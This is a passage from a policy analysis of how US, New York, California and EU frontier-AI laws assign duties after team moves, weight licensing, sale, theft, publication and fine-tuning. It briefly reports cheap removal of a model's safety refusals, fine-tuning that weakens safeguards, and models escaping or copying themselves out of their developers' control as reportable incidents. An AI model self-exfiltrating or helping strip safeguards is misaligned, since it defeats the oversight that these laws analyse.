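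Under such a rule, L's chief scientist would still be answerable, even at H, for having skipped a safety test on M. L would also have to name a replacement, so the regulator would quickly learn if L had nobody suitable. But the rule would not give H any duties, and it would not help anyone repair M, because the scientist no longer has any authority over it.

A second possibility is to require notice when a team moves. L and H might both have to inform the regulator if, within a year, a third or more of the people who ran L's largest training run joined the same employer. The one-year period would stop H from avoiding the rule by hiring in small groups. The ownership registers in New York and Illinois would not record such a move, because the departure of 60 researchers doesn't change who owns either company. Giving notice would take little effort and wouldn't commit the regulator to any action,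 but it would help only if the regulator had the power to act on it.

The most far-reaching option is to treat H as L's successor, which ordinary American company law would seldom do. A buyer of a company's assets does not usually inherit its liabilities, except in cases such as fraud or when the buyer is really the same company under a new name. Courts often look for the same owners in both companies, and L and H have different owners.

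Labour law more readily treats a new company as the successor to an old one. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a new company had bought a failed textile firm's equipment and hired many of its workers. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain with the old workers' union, because it carried on substantially the same business and most of its workers came from the old firm. L's 60 researchers would be a tiny minority of H's staff, so a frontier-model law should instead consider what share of L's team had moved.

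The successor rule should also be limited to what H can do. H has the people who could build M's successor, so the rule could reasonably require H to publish a safety framework and protect its technical secrets from the day the team arrives. L still sells M, so it should keep reporting incidents involving M. The rule could apply only where H has both hired much of the team and obtained a licence or a promise not to sue. A written licence or promise is easy to check, and ordinary recruitment seldom involves either.

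### Objections

Researchers should be free to change jobs, and some leave because they think their employer is careless. A rule that made them expensive to hire could keep them there against their will. This is a serious objection to personal liability and a reason not to count small moves. It is a weaker objection to notice or successor duties, which fall on companies. If those duties cost H $10 million a year, as assumed earlier for L, they would probably not deter a company that is paying $650 million for a licence.

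California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 its ban has expressly covered agreements signed in other states. Some economists credit the ban with helping Silicon Valley grow. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so L cannot keep its team by contract. But the ban concerns workers' promises not to compete, so it would not prevent the state from requiring a company that hires a team to publish a safety framework.

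Deciding who belongs to the team is harder. A frontier model depends on people who gather data, write code for the chips and design tests, and some of their knowledge is in software that stays behind. The Inflection deal was easy to classify because nearly everyone left. Most of Character.AI's staff stayed in 2024, so a headcount test would have missed that deal. Yet Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, was probably worth more to Google than many of the others together. A law could instead require each developer to list its key technical staff in advance, as British banks list their managers, but a developer might leave off anyone it expected to lose.

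Automation could make headcounts even less useful. The CMA assumed in 2024 that people keep a model from becoming obsolete. If AI systems can do much of that work, L's remaining 20 researchers may be able to use M to build its successor. H, which has a licence to M, might not need 60 people either. The licence and the computing power would then be better evidence of who can build the next model than the list of employees.

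### Lab L and company H after the move

Suppose H has never trained a model, uses M only in-house, and does not control L. L still sells M, including in Europe, but cuts its spending on AI development from $500 million to $50 million a year.

| Definition | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Frontier developer | Outside until it starts a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations |
| Illinois | Frontier developer, though L could dispute it | Outside until it trains a frontier model |
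| EU AI Act | Provider of M | Not a provider |
| Index score of 150, binding whoever trained the model | Covered | Outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Outside | Covered if it spends, or plans to spend, over $1 billion this year on general-purpose AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | Large for about 14 months, then only a frontier developer | Outside until it starts training a frontier model |
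| Successor rule | Keeps its duties for M | Covered from the day the team arrives |

In Illinois, L's argument is that it is no longer a developer, because the act defines the term in the present tense and L no longer trains anything. A court would probably reject this argument, because otherwise every lab would stop being a developer between training runs.

Of the existing and proposed triggers in the table, only Ball and Ramakrishnan's could cover H before it starts a large run. This gap matters little when the hiring company is Google or Microsoft, which develop very large models of their own, but a newcomer that hires a frontier team may spend months on experiments, and on using M in-house, before its first large run.

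In California, if L's $650 million licence fee counts as revenue, L's total for the year rises from $200 million to $850 million, above the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. L would enter that category the following January and have to write its first safety framework just after losing most of the people who could write it. A year later, it would drop back to the lower tier. H could avoid this by paying L's shareholders directly for some of their shares, so that the money never passed through L's accounts.

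## Who answers for weights that are licensed, sold, stolen or published?

Company H can run or alter its licensed copy of M without asking L, but current laws don't make H responsible for M. A law could instead apply to whoever holds the weights. No frontier-model law does this as a general rule, though possession matters in some provisions.

### The case for possession

Whoever holds M's weights can run the model, secure it against theft, alter it or withdraw it from use. A company that trained M and then gave away its only copy can do none of these. Duties to secure or withdraw the model therefore suit the holder better than the trainer.

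American law already regulates whoever possesses certain dangerous things. A laboratory that keeps anthrax or any other germ or toxin on the federal list of "select agents" must register with the government and follow security rules, no matter who first isolated the strain.

Weights are harder to keep track of, because anyone with access can copy them perfectly and quickly. If M has a trillion weights and L stores each in one byte, the whole model fits on a portable one-terabyte drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes a little more than two hours:

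8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

A regulator could supervise three companies that hold M, but not 30,000 people who do. Each holder can delete only its own copy, so nobody can withdraw M completely without controlling every copy.

Legislators would have to define possession carefully. A storage company may keep an encrypted backup of M that it cannot open, while a customer who sends M questions over the internet uses the model without holding any weights. A rule that bound only those able to run M from their own copy would exclude both. Even under that rule, possession is a poor basis for duties about training, because a holder can't tell from the weights what data L used.

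EU officials already consider who controls the weights in one narrow situation, when a customer fine-tunes a model through its maker's online service. The maker usually keeps the weights, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) call control over them an important factor in deciding whether the maker or the customer modified the model.

### Licences and hosting

Suppose L wants to offer M through cloud company C. L can rent machines from C and keep the weights to itself, or it can give C a copy to run as C's own service. Customers may not notice the difference, but in the second arrangement C can see how people use M, while L may not be able to. Amazon described its Bedrock service in 2025 as using the second arrangement, with outside developers having no access to the accounts where their models ran or to what customers typed.

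The American laws require L to report incidents in both arrangements. If one of C's customers used M to attack a hospital, C might find out the same day, while L might learn of it from the news. L's reporting deadline would not start running until then. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential reporting channel open to the public, so C could report the attack but would not have to.

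L could require C in the licence to pass on such information. But a regulator cannot enforce a private contract, and a small lab may have little bargaining power over a large cloud company, especially one that also supplies its chips.

Under the FRONTIER Act, L could also delay publishing its transparency report if it supplied M under an agreement that was confidential for security reasons. It could wait until it first released M without such an agreement, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce by the time of the confidential release.

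Under the EU guidelines, a maker places a model on the EU market when it first offers the model there through a cloud service or copies it onto a customer's own machines. L is therefore the provider in both arrangements with C, unless its licence excludes the EU market.

It is less clear who the provider is if C sells an unchanged M in Europe under its own brand. The AI Act's phrase "under its own name or trademark" seems to describe C, but a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed, and C did neither. L probably remains the provider, because it first supplied M to C. Under the act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes that system's provider. There is no similar rule for models, so C's customers might not know that L is responsible for the model they are using.

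### Selling a model outright

Suppose L sells M to company B and deletes its own copies. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have made B the large developer only if L transferred all its rights in the model to B, including the right to resell it.

This was a sensible answer to a complete sale, but it depended on legal rights rather than on who had the weights. If L kept a right to use M for research, L would have stayed responsible even if B ran the whole business. But if L gave up every right and forgot to erase a backup, B would have become responsible while L still held a copy that someone could steal. Whether US copyright protects weights is also unsettled, since people don't write them. A lab can protect weights as a trade secret, but only until it publishes them.

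The New York State Legislature dropped this rule in its amending act, so L remains the frontier developer of M after the sale. If L is large, New York would learn of the sale from L's updated disclosure statement, but the state could not require anything of B.

In Europe, L would normally remain the provider if it had already placed M on the market. If it had not, the sale to B could itself count as placing M on the market. B could then sell M across Europe while L, which no longer had the weights, kept the provider's duties.

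A better transfer rule would keep L responsible until B had registered and shown that it could carry out the developer's duties. It would also stop L from shedding those duties by selling M to a shell company. American nuclear law has a roughly similar rule, under which a reactor's owner cannot transfer its operating licence without the regulator's written consent.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies M gains nearly everything that a buyer would. A test based only on possession would make the thief a responsible party, but a thief will not publish a safety framework or report incidents, and may work for a foreign government. Criminal law already forbids the theft, so the useful duties are those that L owes before and after it.

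L's duties before a theft depend on its size and location. California requires a large frontier developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but L on its own does not qualify as one. The FRONTIER Act's similar requirement for "nonpublic" weights would apply to L. In the EU, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which would include the building where L keeps its servers.

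The laws disagree more about what L must report afterwards. In California, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the authorities may have lost months in which they could have warned likely victims. New York's original bill covered theft, accidental release and "escape" of the weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so L would have 72 hours to report any theft or unauthorised access. The European Commission treats both the theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the company's control as serious incidents.

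Early reporting is better, because a stolen model is most dangerous when nobody knows it was stolen. But L would have to report some minor break-ins, and the regulator would have to keep the resulting list of weaknesses secret.

It would be unfair to hold L responsible for everything a thief does with M, but a rule that ended L's duties at the moment of theft would reward poor security. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, which is a reasonable compromise. L would have to plan for theft, and the government could penalise it for breaking its own security plan without proving what the thief did later.

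A leak can also make weights public. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover those people had already downloaded.

### What L still owes after publishing M

If L publishes M deliberately, it loses control of the copies, as Meta did, but it remains the company that trained the model. All three state laws still apply to it. L can still test M before release, publish what it found and report incidents it hears about.

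Security duties mostly end once the weights are published, since they are no longer "unreleased" or "nonpublic". Incident duties continue in a weaker form. Under the FRONTIER Act, L would have to report a catastrophe that a stranger caused with M, once L had learned enough to believe it had happened. The act also lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident. The phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes its operators' control, though read literally it could include publication.

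The bill has a more useful provision for the release of weights. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model with a "substantial modification". The term includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill lists releasing the weights as an example. If L sold access to M for a year and then published the weights, it would have to publish a second report, including the results of any risk assessments made under its safety framework.

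California also requires a report on a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but L could argue that M has not changed, because every weight is the same. The change is in who can remove the safeguards, and a model's refusal to help with an attack is much less reliable when the attacker can retrain it. The federal definition deals with this directly, at the last moment when L can still change its mind. L might still argue under that definition that no new assessment was needed, but the Under Secretary's rules on modifications could remove that excuse.

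### Europe's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because outsiders can learn little about either from open weights.

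The exemptions apply only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The European Commission says a licence fails this test if, for example, it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences fail for the second reason, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

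Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is a closer case. It also treats large businesses differently, but only requires them to display the model's name prominently. The guidelines allow licences to require credit, so this condition probably does not disqualify the model. A provider may also include proportionate safety restrictions and sell optional support. It loses the exemptions if users must buy support to get the model, or if the model is available only on the provider's own paid website.

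The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, and the act presumes that M has systemic risk, so L has the full set of duties even if it gives M away. If the Commission ordered L to withdraw M, L could comply by deleting M from its own page and asking hosts to do the same, but copies on private machines would remain.

The limit is well chosen, because openness makes a model easier to inspect but no less dangerous. The exemption from having a representative is less satisfactory. It saves small foreign developers money, but it may leave the EU with no local contact for a model that others are already running there.

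### When the maker is in China

Many of the most widely used open models come from Chinese companies. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating the use of these models in America. The committees' Republican chairmen published the investigation in November. They warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products "without disclosing its origin".

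Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three companies in the investigation used Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US provider's machines, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. The third company, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

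A definition based on training makes Alibaba and Moonshot the developers, and American regulators can hardly reach them. New York's law, by its terms, covers a foreign frontier model that operates in the state, but a fine has little effect on a company with no assets there. It is less certain whether California's law applies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's act has no express territorial limit, while the state's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

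Some of these models would escape anyway because of the compute threshold. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2.5 are 32 billion active weights and about 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 6 × 10^24

That is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and also below the European one. This model would not make Moonshot a frontier developer even if the company moved to San Francisco.

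A model trained with little compute can still be dangerous. The chairmen report that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, can build complete cyberattack tools without human help. An American lab judged it about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, testers spent about $4,400 to get Zhipu's model to refuse only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from roughly 95%.

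Most of the remedies proposed in Washington would apply to users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Senator Tom Cotton had already called for a ban covering agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. The administration has discussed a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope the publicity will discourage companies from using them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

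Rules based on a model's origin suit a government worried about dependence on China. They are less suited to catastrophic risk, because they treat a small Qwen model that summarises phone calls the same as Zhipu's model, and ignore an open model from Texas that is as dangerous as Zhipu's. A bill of materials helps with both. If somebody finds a serious fault in a model, a regulator needs to know which products contain that model, and the chairmen point out that copies of a model are harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

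### The American export rule on weights

The US government once had a rule that regulated the weights themselves. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week, in January 2025. The framework limited chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It largely exempted transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

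The duty fell on whoever sent the weights abroad, whether or not that company had trained the model. L would have needed an export licence to install M on a Brazilian bank's servers, and so would H to install its licensed copy there. A possession rule should work this way, since the government was concerned with where the weights went.

The rule did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one. L could therefore have needed permission to send M to a bank in Brazil but not to publish it. Published weights were exempt because American export rules generally exclude published information and a ban on publishing would raise free-speech problems. Few labs would have given away their main product to avoid a licence application. But the exemption left the government with no control over publication, the one kind of transfer that nobody can reverse.

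Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework because it said the rules would stifle American innovation, and it told officials not to enforce them. Export rules also do little to restrict foreign models coming into the United States. Zhipu is on one of the Commerce Department's restricted lists, but Americans can still download its weights.

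### Should hosts and large users take over?

When the maker is abroad or has lost control of the model, a regulator can instead reach the companies running it. A commercial host knows which models it offers and can see at least some of what customers do with them. It can test a model before offering it, suspend a customer and remove the model from its service. EU product law has long taken a similar approach to physical goods. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer has to check that the manufacturer has done the required tests and paperwork. The AI Act applies this approach to high-risk systems but not to general-purpose models.

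One argument against holding hosts responsible for the models they offer is that they know little about them. A host cannot summarise the data Alibaba used to train a model, and inspecting the weights will not reliably reveal a hidden flaw. Repositories such as Hugging Face carry more than a million models, most of them small, and could not examine each one. The EU guidelines accordingly treat the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. If hosts were fully responsible for every model, many would offer only those from a few rich companies that could promise to cover the hosts' losses.

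Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports a broader argument that thirty-two companies and industry groups made in July 2026. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as strong as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates other risks. Several signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make money when people run open models, but their point about defenders is still a good reason not to ban hosting.

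Attackers can also run M on a rented server to avoid a host that checks its customers. M's trillion weights would fit in the memory of a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, which would cost $16 an hour to rent at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A company that rents out bare machines may not know that M is on them, and could find out only by inspecting its customers' data. The chairmen's report describes attacks on South Korean banks this autumn in which the intruder used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A duty on commercial hosts would not necessarily have stopped these attacks, since anyone can run such a model privately.

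These objections are strongest against making hosts responsible for everything. They are much weaker against requiring companies that knowingly sell access to a highly capable model to test it first, report incidents and remove stolen weights when notified. These duties would have to depend on the model's capability, because a compute threshold would miss Kimi K2.5.

Requiring a safety framework from a large user such as Airbnb would waste time, because its customer service is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Keeping a list of the models it uses would take little work, and DoorDash's answers to Congress suggest that a large company can already produce one. The list would matter in an emergency, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months.

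### M after publication

Suppose L has sold access to M for a year and now publishes it under a free licence. Cloud company C sells access to an unchanged copy, and a large retailer runs another copy for its own customer service. Neither company has trained a frontier model or spends much on AI research.

| Definition | L | Cloud company C | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developer | Outside | Outside |
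| RAISE Act as first passed | Large developer, since a free licence does not transfer all its rights | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Provider, with full duties for systemic risk | Not the provider of M | Not the provider of M |
| Index score of 150, binding whoever trained the model | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Large; owes a second transparency report | Outside | Outside |
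| Withdrawn export rule | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Possession of weights | Covered while it keeps a copy | Covered | Covered, like everyone else who downloads M |

Apart from possession, every definition that covers anyone covers only L. That works while L exists and has staff who understand M. But published weights can outlast the company that made them. If L closed next year, C could keep selling M to thousands of customers, and none of the current laws would give C any duties as the model's developer or provider.

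## When does fine-tuning make someone a new developer?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train the model further and sell the result under a new name. Clearly, a shop that fine-tunes the model on its returns policy is a user, while a company that doubles the model's training is making something new. The EU and California have both tried to draw the line between these cases by counting the modifier's training compute, but they count it differently.

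### One third of the original's compute

The EU's AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The Commission's FAQ adds that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

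For M, the threshold is 4 × 10^25 operations. The Commission made it relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights, P, unchanged, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D,

6 × P × D(new) > (6 × P × D(original)) / 3 whenever D(new) > D(original) / 3

In effect, a modifier meets the test if it trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer. If L trained M on 20 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, a modifier would need more than about 6.7 trillion, and few businesses have that much text.

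If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For M, this lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10^24. A company that adds 10^25 operations to M would then be a provider if L kept M's compute secret, but not if L published enough for an estimate. It is odd for the company's status to depend on what L discloses, but without some fallback a modifier could avoid becoming a provider by not asking how much compute the original took.

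The duties also change abruptly at the threshold. For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. But M counts as a model with systemic risk, so a company that crosses the threshold by modifying M takes on the full duties for such models. Increasing the added compute from 3.9 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 operations would take the company from none of these duties to all of them. The Commission's reason is that L could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risk.

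Someone should still keep track of smaller changes, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the act nor the guidelines specify who. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. L would then have to update M's documentation for changes made by strangers, most of whom it would never hear of.

### California's two attempts

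Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which was later vetoed, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Copies with less fine-tuning or none, and copies connected to new tools, would have counted as "covered model derivatives". The original developer would have had to take reasonable precautions against derivatives causing critical harm. Later amendments added the $10 million cost condition.

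SB 53 has no separate threshold for those who modify an existing model, and its two main definitions suggest different answers. A frontier model's compute includes both the original training run and later training, so every fine-tuned version of M is a frontier model. But in Counsel Stack's text of the law, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the frontier model threshold.

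On a narrow reading, only the person's own compute counts. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to M has used only that much, so it is not a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the company meets the specification if its model does, because the specification adds the original run to the later training. The company would then be a frontier developer, but so would anyone else who fine-tuned M, however briefly. An airline with revenue above $500 million that fine-tuned M to answer questions about baggage would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk.

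A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, which gives "has used" its ordinary meaning and does not cover the airline. The sentence about later training still has a purpose on that reading, because it makes a lab count the compute from its own reinforcement learning. New York's amended law has the same wording and the same ambiguity. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them, so at least some lawyers do not treat the narrow reading as settled. The broad reading is easier to defend in Illinois, where the definition does not refer to the compute a person has used.

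### Three firms in a row

Suppose firm X adds 3 × 10^25 operations of training to M and publishes the result. Firm Y then adds the same amount to X's model, and firm Z adds the same amount to Y's. The EU guidelines compare each modification with "the original model", but they do not specify which model in a chain is the original. It could be M, or it could be the model each firm started from.

| Firm | Model's total compute after its work | Threshold if M is the original | Threshold if the model received is the original |
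|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Y | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Z | 2.1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |

No firm passes its threshold under either interpretation. Together the firms have added 9 × 10^25 operations, three quarters of what L used, yet L is still the only provider. If "the original" means the model each firm received, the rule becomes more lenient as the chain gets longer, because each firm's work raises the next firm's threshold.

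The outcome is less certain than it appears in the table, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A firm that used 3 × 10^25 operations could honestly report as much as 4.3 × 10^25 and conclude that it was a provider.

The table below compares the chain with a single firm that does all the extra training itself.

| Rule | X, Y and Z, adding 3 × 10^25 each | One firm adding 9 × 10^25 |
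|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, if the firms know or can estimate M's compute | Not providers | Provider |
| EU guidelines, fallback threshold | Providers | Provider |
| SB 1047 | Developers | Developer |
| SB 53, narrow reading | Outside | Outside |
| SB 53, broad reading | Frontier developers | Frontier developer |

SB 1047 would have covered all three firms, since each used exactly the minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each would also have met the later cost condition, because that much compute costs about $42 million at the prices assumed earlier. But SB 1047 would not have covered six firms that each added half as much, leaving L to take precautions against all of their versions.

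Any threshold that applies to each modification separately has this weakness. The Commission could avoid it by counting all the training since the last version that had a provider. X would still be below the threshold, but Y would cross it, because the added training would total 6 × 10^25 operations. Y would have duties that X did not, although it had done no more work than X. This seems acceptable, since Y chose to build on a version that nobody had documented. Y could follow the rule only if X had disclosed its compute, so the law would also have to require every modifier above some modest size to publish that figure.

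### Distillation and New York's repealed clause

Distillation, which trains a new model on M's outputs, can give a company much of M's ability without altering M. The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train M. If the new model starts from an existing open model, the one-third test compares the compute for the new training with the compute used to train that open model, not M.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of several open models from Alibaba and Meta that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its own reasoning model, R1. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if each example averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through the set twice, the fine-tuning would have used 16 billion tokens. Alibaba had trained the base model on 18 trillion, so the fine-tuning was less than a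 thousandth of the original training, far below the one-third threshold.

JD Supra reports that New York's original rule on distilled models, with its $5 million threshold, became law when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, later repealed the rule.

The clause may have been in force for about a week. An early version of the act, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. If the signed act kept that schedule, it took effect on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the repeal on 27 March, and probably nobody had to comply in between.

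The clause would have covered fewer companies than it seemed to, because its duties applied only to large developers, and a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled M for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have stopped companies that were already large developers from claiming that their cheap distilled models were exempt.

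The early version also defined distillation narrowly, as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities through supervised learning, in which the student learns to reproduce given answers. This excluded students as large as their teachers and models whose teachers only graded their attempts during reinforcement learning. A broader definition would have covered too much, because the web now contains so much text written by AI that almost any new model learns something from the outputs of a stronger one.

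A better clause could drop the $100 million condition and apply to anyone who deliberately trains on a frontier model's outputs and ends up with a model that has similar dangerous abilities. It would be hard to enforce. If L sells access to M over the internet, L may see in its logs that a customer is collecting millions of answers. But L has no such record once it has published M, because the distiller can produce the answers on its own machines.

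### Composer 2 under the EU rules

Cursor did most of the training for Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, by the estimate in the previous section. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, as a Cursor vice-president said, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25, nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 in Europe if the model is general-purpose. Cursor could argue that the model is not general-purpose, because most of the added training was on code.

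Cursor might also have heavier duties than Moonshot. Under the guidelines, a company that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them, which brings Composer 2 to about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which Kimi K2.5 did not reach. Cursor would have the full duties unless it showed that Composer 2 was not among the most advanced models. None of the American state laws would cover Composer 2 on either reading, because even the total is about a quarter of their threshold.

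The one-third test works well for Cursor, which chose most of the training data, knows how it trained the model and sells it under its own name. Most products built on open models are probably very different. Airbnb's customised Qwen assistants, for example, answer guests and hosts, which seems unlikely to take a third of the compute Alibaba used to train the original model.

### Small changes and large ones

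The one-third test is much worse at finding dangerous modifications. Testers removed nearly all of the refusals from Zhipu's open model for about $4,400. If spent entirely on chips at the prices assumed earlier, that sum would buy about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the guidelines (a third of 10^23) and less than a thousandth of the fallback for a model like M.

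A modifier can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data could make it somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests. The shop that taught M its returns policy might weaken M's safeguards without noticing, especially if it tested only whether M got the policy right.

Cheap modifications can also add abilities. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques, such as giving a model a web browser or a program that lets it check its own work, need no further training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count them.

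Conversely, a company might use 5 × 10^25 operations to teach M several languages it handled badly. The company would become a provider with full systemic-risk duties, although M might be no better at anything dangerous. The threshold can even discourage safety work, since compute used to make M harder to misuse also counts toward it.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a good deal without changing its risk much. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity deliberately reversed DeepSeek's choices about what the model would refuse, though many users would call the change an improvement. Someone else could use similar methods to remove refusals that matter for safety.

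### Measuring the change itself

A law could base the test on how the modified model behaves instead of how much training went into it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares measuring the change in behaviour directly with using a proxy such as compute or the amount of new data. A proxy is faster and cheaper, but researchers first have to establish that it predicts the change in behaviour.

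Direct measurement can compare the models' overall abilities or their individual answers, and the results can be very different. If M and a modified version each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, their scores are identical, but if they miss different questions, they disagree on 40. Neither measure is quite suited to a safety law, because removing M's refusals might change only one answer in a thousand, but the changed answers could be the ones that matter most.

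Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold and argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. That's right, but legislators don't need such a point. They could ask whether the modified model is noticeably more dangerous than the original, using the same tests for dangerous abilities and checks on safeguards that the original developer has already run.

The AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the act's requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the concept to several cases, including one in which a general-purpose system gains agentic capabilities.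 The intended-purpose test cannot apply to M, which has no single purpose. The test for unplanned changes is more useful, since L could specify which modifications it had tested for.

The Commission may be moving in this direction too. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer AI Office answers, under which a modifier's obligations may depend on its operational control over the resulting system as well as the extent of the change.

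### Should the law regulate modifiers at all?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is the fullest treatment of this question. It uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, including by connecting it to tools. It supports regulating downstream developers directly only if both their modification has raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and regulating them would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what rules for the original developer achieve.

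They worry mainly about how many people direct regulation could cover. Modifiers range from hobbyists to large corporations, and a regulator could not supervise them all. Start-ups might give up or ignore the law. A modifier with only online access to a model may also be unable to investigate or repair problems they have caused.

The alternative is to make the original developer guard against modification. L could check who wants to fine-tune M through its online service, watch for dangerous training data and withdraw access. It could refuse fine-tuning above, say, 10% of M's original compute, or run extra checks before allowing it. It could also assume, as a margin of safety, that customers will make M somewhat more capable than it was in L's own tests.

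Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models, since L cannot watch or stop anyone who has the weights. Even with a closed model, L cannot predict every modification. Strict rules might lead L to forbid fine-tuning altogether, which would hurt useful businesses and leave more power with a few labs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, similarly argued in 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that SB 1047 would discourage them from sharing their work.

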